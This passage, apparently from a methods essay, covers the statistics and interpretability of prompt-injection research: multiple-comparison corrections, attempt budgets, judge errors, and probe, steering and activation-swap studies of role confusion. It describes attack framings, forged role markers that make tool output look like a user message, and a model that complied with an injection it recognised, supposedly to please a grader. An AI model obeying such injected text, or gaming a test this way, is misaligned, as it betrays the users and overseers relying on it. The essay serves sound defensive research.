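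For three or more conditions, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired method with repeated-measures analysis and mixed models. It suggests checking a mixed model against Miller's clustered formula, because the model assumes the same degree of similarity within every group, which may not be true of real groups.

### Four framings, six comparisons

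The wording experiment in Rashidi's study of injection depth is a good case for these methods. Rashidi put the attack in the first tool result and gave GPT-4o-mini the same 20 scenarios under four framings, without changing the requested action or target.

| Framing of the attack | Successes out of 20 | Fisher p against authority |
|---|---|---|
| Authority (an urgent official order) | 12 | |
| Helpful (a benefit to the user) | 11 | 1.000 |
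| Persona (a new role for the agent) | 15 | 0.501 |
| Neutral (a plain instruction) | 5 | 0.054 |

Rashidi concludes that no pairwise comparison reaches significance, but tested each framing only against authority. The largest gap in the table is between persona (15) and neutral (5), and Fisher's test gives p = 0.004 for that comparison.

Testing more pairs of framings makes it more likely that at least one gap will look significant by chance, so a search for the largest gap needs a correction. Four framings make six pairs. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects across every pair, not just the ones a user chooses to report. One of its methods, Holm's, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. With six comparisons, the corrected p-value for persona against neutral is 0.023, which is still below the usual 0.05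 threshold. For authority against neutral, it is 0.27.

Because the framings were tested on the same scenarios, a paired test fits better than Fisher's. The paper doesn't give the result for each scenario under each framing, but its success counts for the five task categories limit the possible pairs. At one extreme, persona succeeded in ten scenarios where neutral failed, and the reverse never happened. At the other, the split was 13 to 3. McNemar's test gives p-values of 0.002 for the first split and 0.021 for the second, which a strict correction, multiplying by six, raises to 0.012 and 0.13. The evidence that these two texts differ is therefore fairly good, but whether it survives the correction depends on the 20 pairs of outcomes, which the paper could have listed in a short appendix.

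Such a list would also have exposed a mistake in the text, which says that five scenarios resisted every framing, including two about deleting data. The persona framing succeeded in three of the four deletion scenarios, so at most one of them could have resisted every framing.

The authority results have another weakness. Rashidi reused them from the earlier depth experiment instead of running them again alongside the other three, and a provider can change a model between runs. Even at temperature zero, an agent that called no tools in one scenario of the depth experiment made three calls when Rashidi repeated the scenario for another study. Persona and neutral were both run in the new set, so their comparison avoids this problem.

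The experiment can't support a claim about personas in general. Each of the three new framings had only one template, so only one persona wording was tested. The persona text also used stronger language about what the agent must do, so any effect may not have come from the role.

Rashidi calculates that 28 scenarios per framing would give an 80% chance, known as the test's power, of detecting a true gap as large as the one between authority (60%) and neutral (25%). The suggested follow-up of 112 runs, 28 for each framing, would be far too small for the other comparisons. By the same formula, detecting a gap as large as the one between authority (60%) and persona (75%) would take about 150 scenarios per framing. That number would be lower with a paired analysis and higher with a correction for six comparisons.

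### Why interactions need four times the sample

Suppose the tester crosses priming with urgent wording and includes the attack in all four cells. Each cell has n independent runs, so each estimated rate has a variance of v/n, where v is p(1 − p), or about 0.25 for a rate near 50%. The rate is p₁₀ with priming and plain wording, p₀₁ with urgent wording and no priming, p₁₁ with both, and p₀₀ with neither.

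The average effect of priming is

[(p₁₁ + p₁₀) − (p₀₁ + p₀₀)] / 2

The four variances add up to 4v/n, and dividing the whole expression by 2 divides its variance by 4, which leaves v/n. The interaction, the difference between priming's effects under the two wordings, is

(p₁₁ − p₀₁) − (p₁₀ − p₀₀)

The interaction uses the same four rates as the average effect but isn't divided by 2, so its variance stays at 4v/n and its standard error is twice as large. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, the tester needs four times as many runs to estimate the interaction as precisely as the average effect.

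With 100 runs per cell and rates near 50%, the interaction has a standard error of 10 points and a 95% interval of about ±20 points. The interval for the average effect is about ±10 points. If the true interaction is 20 points, this experiment has about an even chance of detecting it. For 80% power, the tester needs roughly 200 runs per cell, compared with 50 for an average effect of the same size.

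Interactions are often smaller than the effects they modify, and an interaction half as large as a main effect needs 16 times the sample to detect. Detecting one as small as the 1.7 points in ContextLure's factorial experiment would take about 27,000 independent runs per cell. Failing to find an interaction with 50 runs per cell is therefore almost no evidence that none exists.

Running the same scenarios in all four cells lets the tester calculate the interaction within each scenario and average the results. The tester should also decide in advance whether to measure the interaction in percentage points or odds. Suppose priming raises success from 10% to 20% with plain wording, and from 50% to 69% with urgent wording. The interaction is 9 percentage points. But priming multiplies the odds of success by about 2.25 in both cases, so a mixed model that uses odds, as most do for yes-or-no outcomes,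 would show no interaction. A company that wants to know how many extra attacks will succeed should use percentage points.

### Equal numbers of attempts

If an attack has a 10% chance of working on each independent try, the chance that at least one of ten tries works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. A long conversation in which the attacker repeats the request at every turn may therefore beat a single message because it offers more chances. The fair comparison for a ten-turn conversation is a set of ten fresh single-message conversations, counted as one success if any of them works. If the long conversation succeeds 80% of the time and the set of ten succeeds 65% of the time, the difference of 15 percentage points can be attributed to the conversation itself.

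Priming turns contain no attack, so they can add attempts only indirectly, for instance by leading the assistant to open the planted message three times instead of once.

Published comparisons often ignore how many tries each attack gets. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine a paper that reported 89% success for its own jailbreak and 31% for a rival. The 89% was based on the most harmful-looking of 392 replies to each request, and the 31% on a single reply. If each reply had a 1% chance of success, 392 tries would produce at least one success 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unmodified requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a very high temperature, and got at least one successful reply for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 elaborate jailbreaks scored 88% on that model with a similar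 number of tries, though with a different judge.

Changing the number of attempts can even reverse a ranking. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared two attacks on the small model Vicuna. An attack based on nested fiction scored 32% with one reply per request, and one based on rewording scored 64% with up to 25. When both were allowed up to five replies, the nested-fiction attack scored 66% and the rewording attack 16%. The change also cut the rewording attack from five parallel searches to one, so the reversal can't be attributed to the number of replies alone. *Response Attack* counts a request as a success in its main results if any of up to three dialogues works, but uses only one dialogue in its ablations. The same variant averages 94.8% in the main results and 78.8% in the ablations.

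The formula can't replace measuring the success rate over repeated tries, because it assumes the attack has the same chance of success in every scenario. An average of 10% per try could mean that every scenario has a 10% chance, or that the attack always works in a tenth of the scenarios and never in the rest. With ten tries, the attack would succeed at least once in 65% of scenarios in the first case, but in only 10% in the second. When Chouldechova and colleagues raised the temperature, the success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% over most of the range, but the rate for the best of 49 replies climbed. This happened because more requests moved from almost no chance of success to a small one.

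The easiest solution is to run every condition up to the same maximum number of attempts and report the results for each number of attempts up to that maximum. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) allows five attempts per case and takes the results for one and three attempts from the same runs.

### Scoring

A rule that checks what the agent did is safer than one that checks how its reply sounds. Nguyen and colleagues used three methods to score jailbreaks translated into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Counting every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success gave a success rate of 96.0%. A classifier trained on human preferences between replies gave 62.7%, and a model that graded how specific and convincing the replies were gave 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the replies and found that 31 just translated the request back into English.

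For the email assistant, the rule could be that the sent folder contains a message to the stranger with the invoice attached. *BrowseSafe++* sets its rule for each case before testing any injection, then checks the agent's answer, the state of the simulated applications, or both. Action-based rules can still produce false successes. An early version of Rashidi's scorer recorded a success whenever the attacker's target appeared in the log and the agent had used any action tool for any purpose. This produced five false successes, two of them in the framing study, which Rashidi corrected before the analysis. With 20 runs per framing, each false success raises a framing's success rate by 5 percentage points.

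Some outcomes still need a judge, such as whether a reply reveals confidential information. If the judge makes different mistakes in different conditions, it can create an effect that doesn't exist. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula:

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and FPR is the share of failures that it counts as successes. In their example, two systems have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%, because most of the judge's errors count failures as successes on the first system and successes as failures on the second.

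A judge who reads the priming could easily misjudge the final action. After ten friendly turns about sending invoices, another invoice may look like part of the job. Testers should therefore show the judge only the rule and each final action, with the actions in random order and the condition names removed. If the judge has to know what the user authorised, the tester can supply a list of approved recipients in the same format for every condition. NAAIMES advises checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. In a priming experiment, that sample should be large enough to estimate the judge's errors in each condition separately.

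Judging errors also accumulate over attempts. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attacks as successes, and the tester calls a scenario vulnerable when any of 100 attempts is marked a success, about 63% of completely safe scenarios will appear vulnerable.

The tester should record crashes, timeouts and garbled replies in their own column. Suppose 40 of 100 primed runs succeed and 20 crash because the conversation is too long, while 40 of 100 neutral runs succeed and none crash. Dropping the crashes gives success rates of 50% and 40%, but this apparent effect of priming may come entirely from which runs finished. The tester should report how many runs were started and how many were completed, along with the primed success rate if all the crashed runs had failed (40%) and if all had succeeded (60%). The rule for repeating a broken run should depend only on the technical fault, not on how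 the attack was going.

### Deciding in advance and testing again

Eight cells make 28 pairs. If none of the conditions had any effect and the 28 tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 76%. Correction deals with this at a cost in power, so it's better to need less of it. Before the first scored run, the tester should write down and date:

- the conditions, with the exact text of each
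- the one or two contrasts that matter most, such as the effect of forwarding turns compared with neutral ones when the attack is present
- the number of scenarios, the runs per scenario and the attempts per run
- the scoring rule, the treatment of invalid runs and the method of analysis

All the other comparisons are still worth reporting, labelled as exploratory.

Fixing the number of scenarios in advance matters because checking the results along the way also makes false positives more likely. If there is no real effect, a tester who analyses the data after each of five equal batches, and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, will still find one about 14% of the time instead of 5%.

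A large p-value isn't enough to show that priming makes no difference, since a tiny experiment would produce one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* sets limits in advance for what counts as equivalent. With a limit of 5 points, the tester could claim equivalence only if the whole interval for the effect lay between −5 and +5. The paper also includes a null test, which compares two samples from an identical model. An injection tester can do the same by running one condition twice under different labels. If the analysis shows a difference, the software, scoring or run order needs fixing first.

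Attacks chosen for their success need to be retested on new scenarios. Suppose 20 wordings all have a true success rate of 30%, and the tester tries each on the same 40 scenarios. The best will typically score about 43% by luck alone. On 40 new scenarios, it will tend to fall back to 30%. Rashidi makes a similar calculation for an attacker who uses the best framing for each task category, and notes that a real attacker wouldn't have had the results needed to choose those framings.

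The new scenarios also have to differ in type from the old ones. If the tester only changes the names and amounts, the scenarios still belong to the same groups, and a wording that happened to suit the old invoices will suit the new ones too. It's safer to divide the scenarios by type at the start, use some types to choose the attack, and leave the rest untouched until the attack's wording is final.

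## Testing an explanation of why the attack worked

An experiment can show that a stage had an effect without showing how. In the invented email test, the earlier invoice forwarding raises the attack's success rate from 12% to 62% under the permissive prompt. The assistant may come to treat sending invoices to outsiders as routine, it may mistake the planted request for another message from the employee, or it may open more of the inbox. Any of these could explain the 50-point increase, but marking more clearly who wrote each message would help mainly with the second.

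The second explanation describes a case of role confusion, the kind of mistake Thomas suspected in the guessing game. Researchers have tested it more directly than most explanations of prompt injection, but they still disagree about what the tests show.

### A measure of how user-like a text appears

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that models infer who is speaking mainly from how a text sounds, and largely ignore the tags that mark its real source. On this account, an agent obeys a command hidden in a web page because the command sounds like something a user would write.

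To test this, Ye and colleagues needed to measure which role a model assigns to a text. Each layer of a model represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from them. They took passages of ordinary web text, wrapped each one in every role's tags, and trained probes to tell which tags surrounded it. Each passage was the same in every version, so the probes could learn only how the tags affect the activations. The researchers call the probability a probe assigns to the user role "Userness".

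They then put messages from real users inside the tags for tool output. Userness stayed between 76% and 88% in four open models, though it should have fallen to almost nothing if the tags determined it.

In the main experiment on injections, an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-20b had to summarise a web page that contained a command to upload a file of passwords. Ye and colleagues kept the wording of the command fixed and varied only the label around it, using 212 labels they had written. Some labels stated that the text came from the user or from a tool, some imitated the chat formats of other models, and 30 mentioned no role. For each of 1,000 runs, they drew a label and one of ten Wikipedia articles at random. They measured Userness on the command alone, leaving out the label and the rest of the page.

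The attack succeeded in 2% of runs in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of runs in the group with the highest. Even among labels that named the user, the attack succeeded more often when Userness was higher.

Because the command was fixed and the labels were random, the experiment gives good evidence that the label affects success. It would take a further argument to show that the label does this by making the model mistake who is speaking.

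### Sounding like a user and being taken for one

A label that names the user makes the command sound more like a user's, which could raise both the probe's reading and the success rate without either causing the other. Suppose a stranger hands a clerk a note saying that the manager wants a bill paid. The clerk may believe the note and pay the bill without mistaking the stranger for the manager. A model might likewise represent a command as coming from a web page and still act on the page's claim that the user wants it carried out.

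Mogford, who ran the experiments on a home computer and found effects in the same direction as the paper's main results, compares the probe to a thermometer, which can show that someone is ill even though cooling it would not cure them. Mogford tried to settle whether the probe measures a cause of the attack's success by changing the activations directly while leaving the text alone, a method called steering.

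These tests used the paper's other attack, which imitates the model's private reasoning instead of a user. Ye and colleagues had found that rewording the forged reasoning in a plainer style cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 10%. Mogford tested 16 harmful requests, each with a styled and a plain forgery, and steered gpt-oss-20b until both forgeries had the same probe score for resembling reasoning. The styled versions still succeeded 75% of the time and the plain ones 25%, which suggested that the probe score did not affect the attack's success.

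Mogford then ran a positive control, a test that should succeed if the method works at all, by steering along the difference between successful and refused attacks. Pushing refused attacks towards success changed their success rate from 25% to 19%, and pushing successful attacks towards refusal changed theirs from 75% to 62%. The steering was evidently too weak to change the model's decisions much in any direction, so the first result is weak evidence.

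Mogford next replaced the activations of the whole styled forgery with those of the plain one. The attack's success rate fell from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size had the same effect. The method was strong enough to weaken the attack, but the effect was not specific to the plain forgery's activations, and Mogford concluded that the question remained open.

### The label as an instrument

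Ye, who posts on the forum LessWrong as charlescye, replied that the paper's causal claim doesn't depend on steering. Ye argued that the directions the probes find measure the model's role perception but don't drive it, so pushing on them needn't change behaviour. Ye's early steering results had looked promising but were not robust.

Ye's argument comes from economics, where researchers often can't directly control the cause they want to study. They look for an instrument, something that randomly influences the cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. Here the label is the instrument, the model's perception of the speaker is the supposed cause, and the attack's success is the outcome.

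With two labels, A and B, the standard calculation is

effect of perception = (success with A − success with B) / (Userness with A − Userness with B)

Suppose label A gives 50% success and a Userness of 0.7, and label B gives 10% and 0.2 (invented figures). The estimate is 40 points divided by 0.5, so moving Userness from 0 to 1 would raise success by 80 points. The calculation needs several assumptions:

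- The choice of label is random. Ye and colleagues drew the labels at random, so this one holds.
- The label changes the model's perception. Labels naming the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness, so it clearly changes the probe's reading.
- Userness is a fair stand-in for perception, which the probe doesn't observe directly.
- A label that raises perceived user-likeness in some runs doesn't lower it in others. Without this, the ratio may not be an average effect for any group of runs.
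- The label affects success only by changing perception. Economists call this the exclusion restriction.

Randomisation does not guarantee the last assumption. If 15 of the 40 points in the example came from some other property of label A, the true effect would be 50 points instead of 80, and researchers could not detect the error from the results for two labels.

Ye defends the explanation by ruling out alternatives. The attack's success can't cause the Userness reading, because the reading comes first. A hidden third factor would have to respond to real role tags, respond to false claims about the role, and cause obedience. Ye argues that any realistic factor like this is either role perception or part of it.

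But this argument depends on a single factor doing all three things, and the label could act by two separate routes. One could raise the Userness reading, while the other could make the model obey without affecting the probe, for example by leading it to believe a claim about what the user wants.

### Looking for another route

The 212 labels allow a partial test of the assumption. If labels work only through perception, and Userness measures perception well, two labels with equal Userness should succeed equally often. Ye and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts success from Userness and the role named in the label. Userness strongly predicted success, but the named role still mattered. Compared with labels naming the assistant at the same Userness, labels naming the user had about 2.3 times the odds of success (p = 0.025), and labels naming a tool had about half the odds (p = 0.043).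 If an assistant label succeeded 20% of the time, a user label with the same Userness would succeed about 37% of the time and a tool label about 12%.

We would expect this if labels also affected the attack's success in a second way. It could also happen if they didn't, because Userness is an imperfect measure. It averages over the command's tokens at one layer, and any part of the model's perception that it misses would show up in the regression as an effect of the named role. The regression therefore neither confirms nor refutes the assumption.

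A sharper test would use pairs of labels that differ only in the role they name. That would rule out explanations based on format, such as a chat header making the web page seem to have ended. It wouldn't rule out the clerk's mistake, because the label would still make a false claim about the user.

Other internal signals also track success. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared five signals on two newer open models, using 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs for each model. Each signal's score is the chance that it ranks a random successful attack above a random harmless input, so guessing gives 0.5. An adapted role probe, which measured resemblance to system text instead of user text, scored 0.82 on Qwen3.6 and 0.80 on Gemma 4. A measure of how far the model's attention had moved away from the user's instruction scored 0.95 and 0.89.

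The shift of attention might be a rival cause, or it might be a later step in the same causal chain, with the model attending to a command because it has mistaken it for the user's. The scores are consistent with both possibilities. They also show that an internal signal can predict success well without causing it, since at most some of the five signals can be causes.

### Changing the role signal directly

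Later steering experiments used stronger methods than Mogford's and had mixed results. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) describes a defence that subtracts a fixed direction from the activations of all tool output, and also tests the direction that separates user text from tool text. Steering along the user–tool direction changed how often gpt-oss-20b followed injections, but not how often Qwen3-30B did. The gpt-oss-20b result supports role confusion as the explanation in the model that Ye and colleagues attacked. The Qwen3-30B result suggests that the explanation may not apply to every model, although the probe may have found the wrong direction there.

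Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, found a similar gap between detecting a command's role and controlling the model's behaviour. Their probes on Qwen-2.5-7B could tell whether a command was an instruction to follow or data to process, even when its format gave no clue. But in AgentDojo's workplace-chat tasks, an edit along this role direction left the injection success rate close to its original 34.6%, while an edit along a direction taken from the difference between hijacked and resisted runs lowered it to 21.2%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate fell from 32.5% to 31.6% with the role direction and to 19.5% with the other.

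In a simpler test, Yu and colleagues took pairs of requests, one for the weather and one for a calculation, and copied the role component of one request's activations into the other. In the later layers, this switched the model's choice of tool in 82% to 98% of cases, even though both requests were ordinary user instructions and so had the same role. The role direction must carry something else in those layers, perhaps including which tool the user wants. A tester who steers along a direction labelled "role" and sees a change in behaviour therefore can't assume that role perception caused it.

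If Ye is right that the probes only measure role perception, failed edits along the probes' directions can't refute the role-confusion theory. The theory then needs other predictions that could fail. A tester could write new labels, measure their Userness, and record the expected success rates before running any attacks.

### Deleting the role markers

In a forum post inspired by this research, Fisher tested models' behavior rather than their internals, making about 5,000 injection attempts on 42 models. Most attempts asked the model to print a meaningless code. In the main comparison, a tool result contained a calm instruction to drop the user's question and reply only with the code. Forged role markers around the instruction made the tool result appear to end and a new user message appear to begin. The control deleted the markers and left every other byte unchanged.

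The results for Claude Opus 5 were:

| How the instruction arrived | Successes out of 6 |
|---|---|
| In a real user message | 6 |
| In the tool result, no markers | 0 |
| In the tool result, generic forged markers | 2 |
| In the tool result, markers in Llama 3's format | 5 |

The control contains the same sentence, so its wording alone can't explain why the attack succeeded with markers. But six trials per condition are very few. If the trials are independent, an exact test gives p = 0.015 for the Llama markers against no markers, and p = 0.45 for the generic markers against no markers. A strict correction for picking the most successful of Fisher's six marker formats raises the smaller value to 0.09. The result also doesn't apply to models in general. Across 16 larger open models, the unmarked instruction succeeded in 33 of 96 trials, so the markers weren't necessary for many of them.

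Even with more trials, the deletion would show only that the markers matter, not how they work. They do at least two things, closing the tool result and opening a user message. Closing the tool result might be enough if the model then stops treating what follows as data. To check, a tester could keep the forged ending but open another tool result instead of a user message. If the attack's success rate stayed high, naming the user would not be essential. The markers might also work because they resemble the control tokens the model saw in training, or because the model treats them as a claim that the text comes from the user, like the clerk's note. Fisher didn't measure activations, so the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

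Another of Fisher's results suggests that an attack can succeed without confusing the model about who is speaking. In its written reasoning, qwen3.5 identified the injection as a prompt injection in 62 of 86 trials, and it complied in 39, so it must have done both in at least 15. According to Fisher, the model guessed in its reasoning that the test's grader wanted it to comply. Written reasoning isn't always a reliable account of why a model acted. But if an attack did succeed this way, a tester who looked only at the success rate would count it as role confusion. Fisher suggests replacing the meaningless code with a goal that makes sense in the situation, so that the scenario looks less like a test.

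### Swapping activations between runs

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, looked for the layers where a change can stop an attack. Their method is similar to replaying a saved conversation with one edit, but they edited the activations and kept the text the same. They gave a model the role of a customer-service agent for an invented company, then told it to abandon that role. For each successful attack, they reran the model and, at one layer, replaced the activations at the last token of the prompt with the average from runs in which the model had resisted. The flip rate is the share of successful attacks that turned into refusals after this change.

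The main model was Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers and 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. In single-turn tests, swaps in the first half of the layers had little effect, but swaps at layer 24 had a flip rate of 91.7%.

They repeated the test with 360 two-turn conversations, made by combining three harmless support questions, 60 topics and two attack templates. The first turn contained only the support question, and the attack came in the second. The attack succeeded in 62 conversations, or 17.2%.

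| Layer where the swap took place | Flip rate in the two-turn conversations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 16 | 11.3% |
| 20 | 66.1% |
| 24 | 87.1% |
| 28 | 85.5% |
| 32 | 74.2% |
| 36 | 48.4% |

The flip rate again peaked at layer 24, at 87.1%. With 62 successes, the 95% interval runs from about 77% to 93%, so the difference from 91.7% could easily be chance. The peak's location is also uncertain, because layers 24 and 28 differ by one conversation and the researchers tested only seven layers. It is safer to conclude that a harmless first turn didn't noticeably move the region where a swap can stop the attack in this model.

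The warm-up may still have affected how often the attack succeeded. The attack succeeded 28% of the time in the single-turn tests, but comparing that rate with the two-turn rate doesn't isolate the warm-up's effect, because the two-turn conversations also used softer attack templates.

The shared peak also does little to explain why the attacks worked. Wen and colleagues describe layer 24 as a point of leverage, not the place where the model computes its decision. In single-turn tests, replacing the output of either of the layer's two main components alone flipped 21.4% of successes, while a full swap in the same experiment flipped 90.5%. Most of the relevant information had already arrived from earlier layers. Role confusion, belief in a false claim and a wish to please the user could all affect the activations at layer 24, and the same swap might reverse any of these effects.

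Swaps also need their own controls, since any large enough change might disrupt a model. For single-turn prompts that sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, the average from resisting runs raised the chance of resistance from 57% to 93%, while a random change of the same size lowered it to 15%, which is good evidence of a specific effect. But when Wen and colleagues hid attacks in retrieved documents, the best flip rate using the average from that set's own resisting runs was 43.3%, the same as with a random change. They report no random control for the two-turn conversations.

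Priming meant to persuade could have a different effect from a question about an order. The three support questions gave the model no reason to trust the user more, make a promise or take a step towards the attack. A history of forwarding invoices does at least the last of these, and it may work through the assistant's own earlier replies. To test this, a tester could pair each primed conversation with a neutral one, keep the attack identical, and copy activations from the neutral run into the primed one. If this removed the extra successes, and neither a random change nor a copy from another primed run did, the copied activations would carry at least part of the priming's effect. The tester should copy activations at the earlier turns as well as at the last token, because the model can still draw on those turns while it writes its reply.

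For agents, one swap may not be enough. Wen and colleagues tried the method on Mistral-7B with cases from InjecAgent and AgentDojo, and it did no better than a random change at any layer. When Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, the highest flip rate was only 21%. Wen and colleagues suggest that the decision in these settings is spread over many generated tokens, so a tester studying the email assistant would probably have to change activations at several steps.
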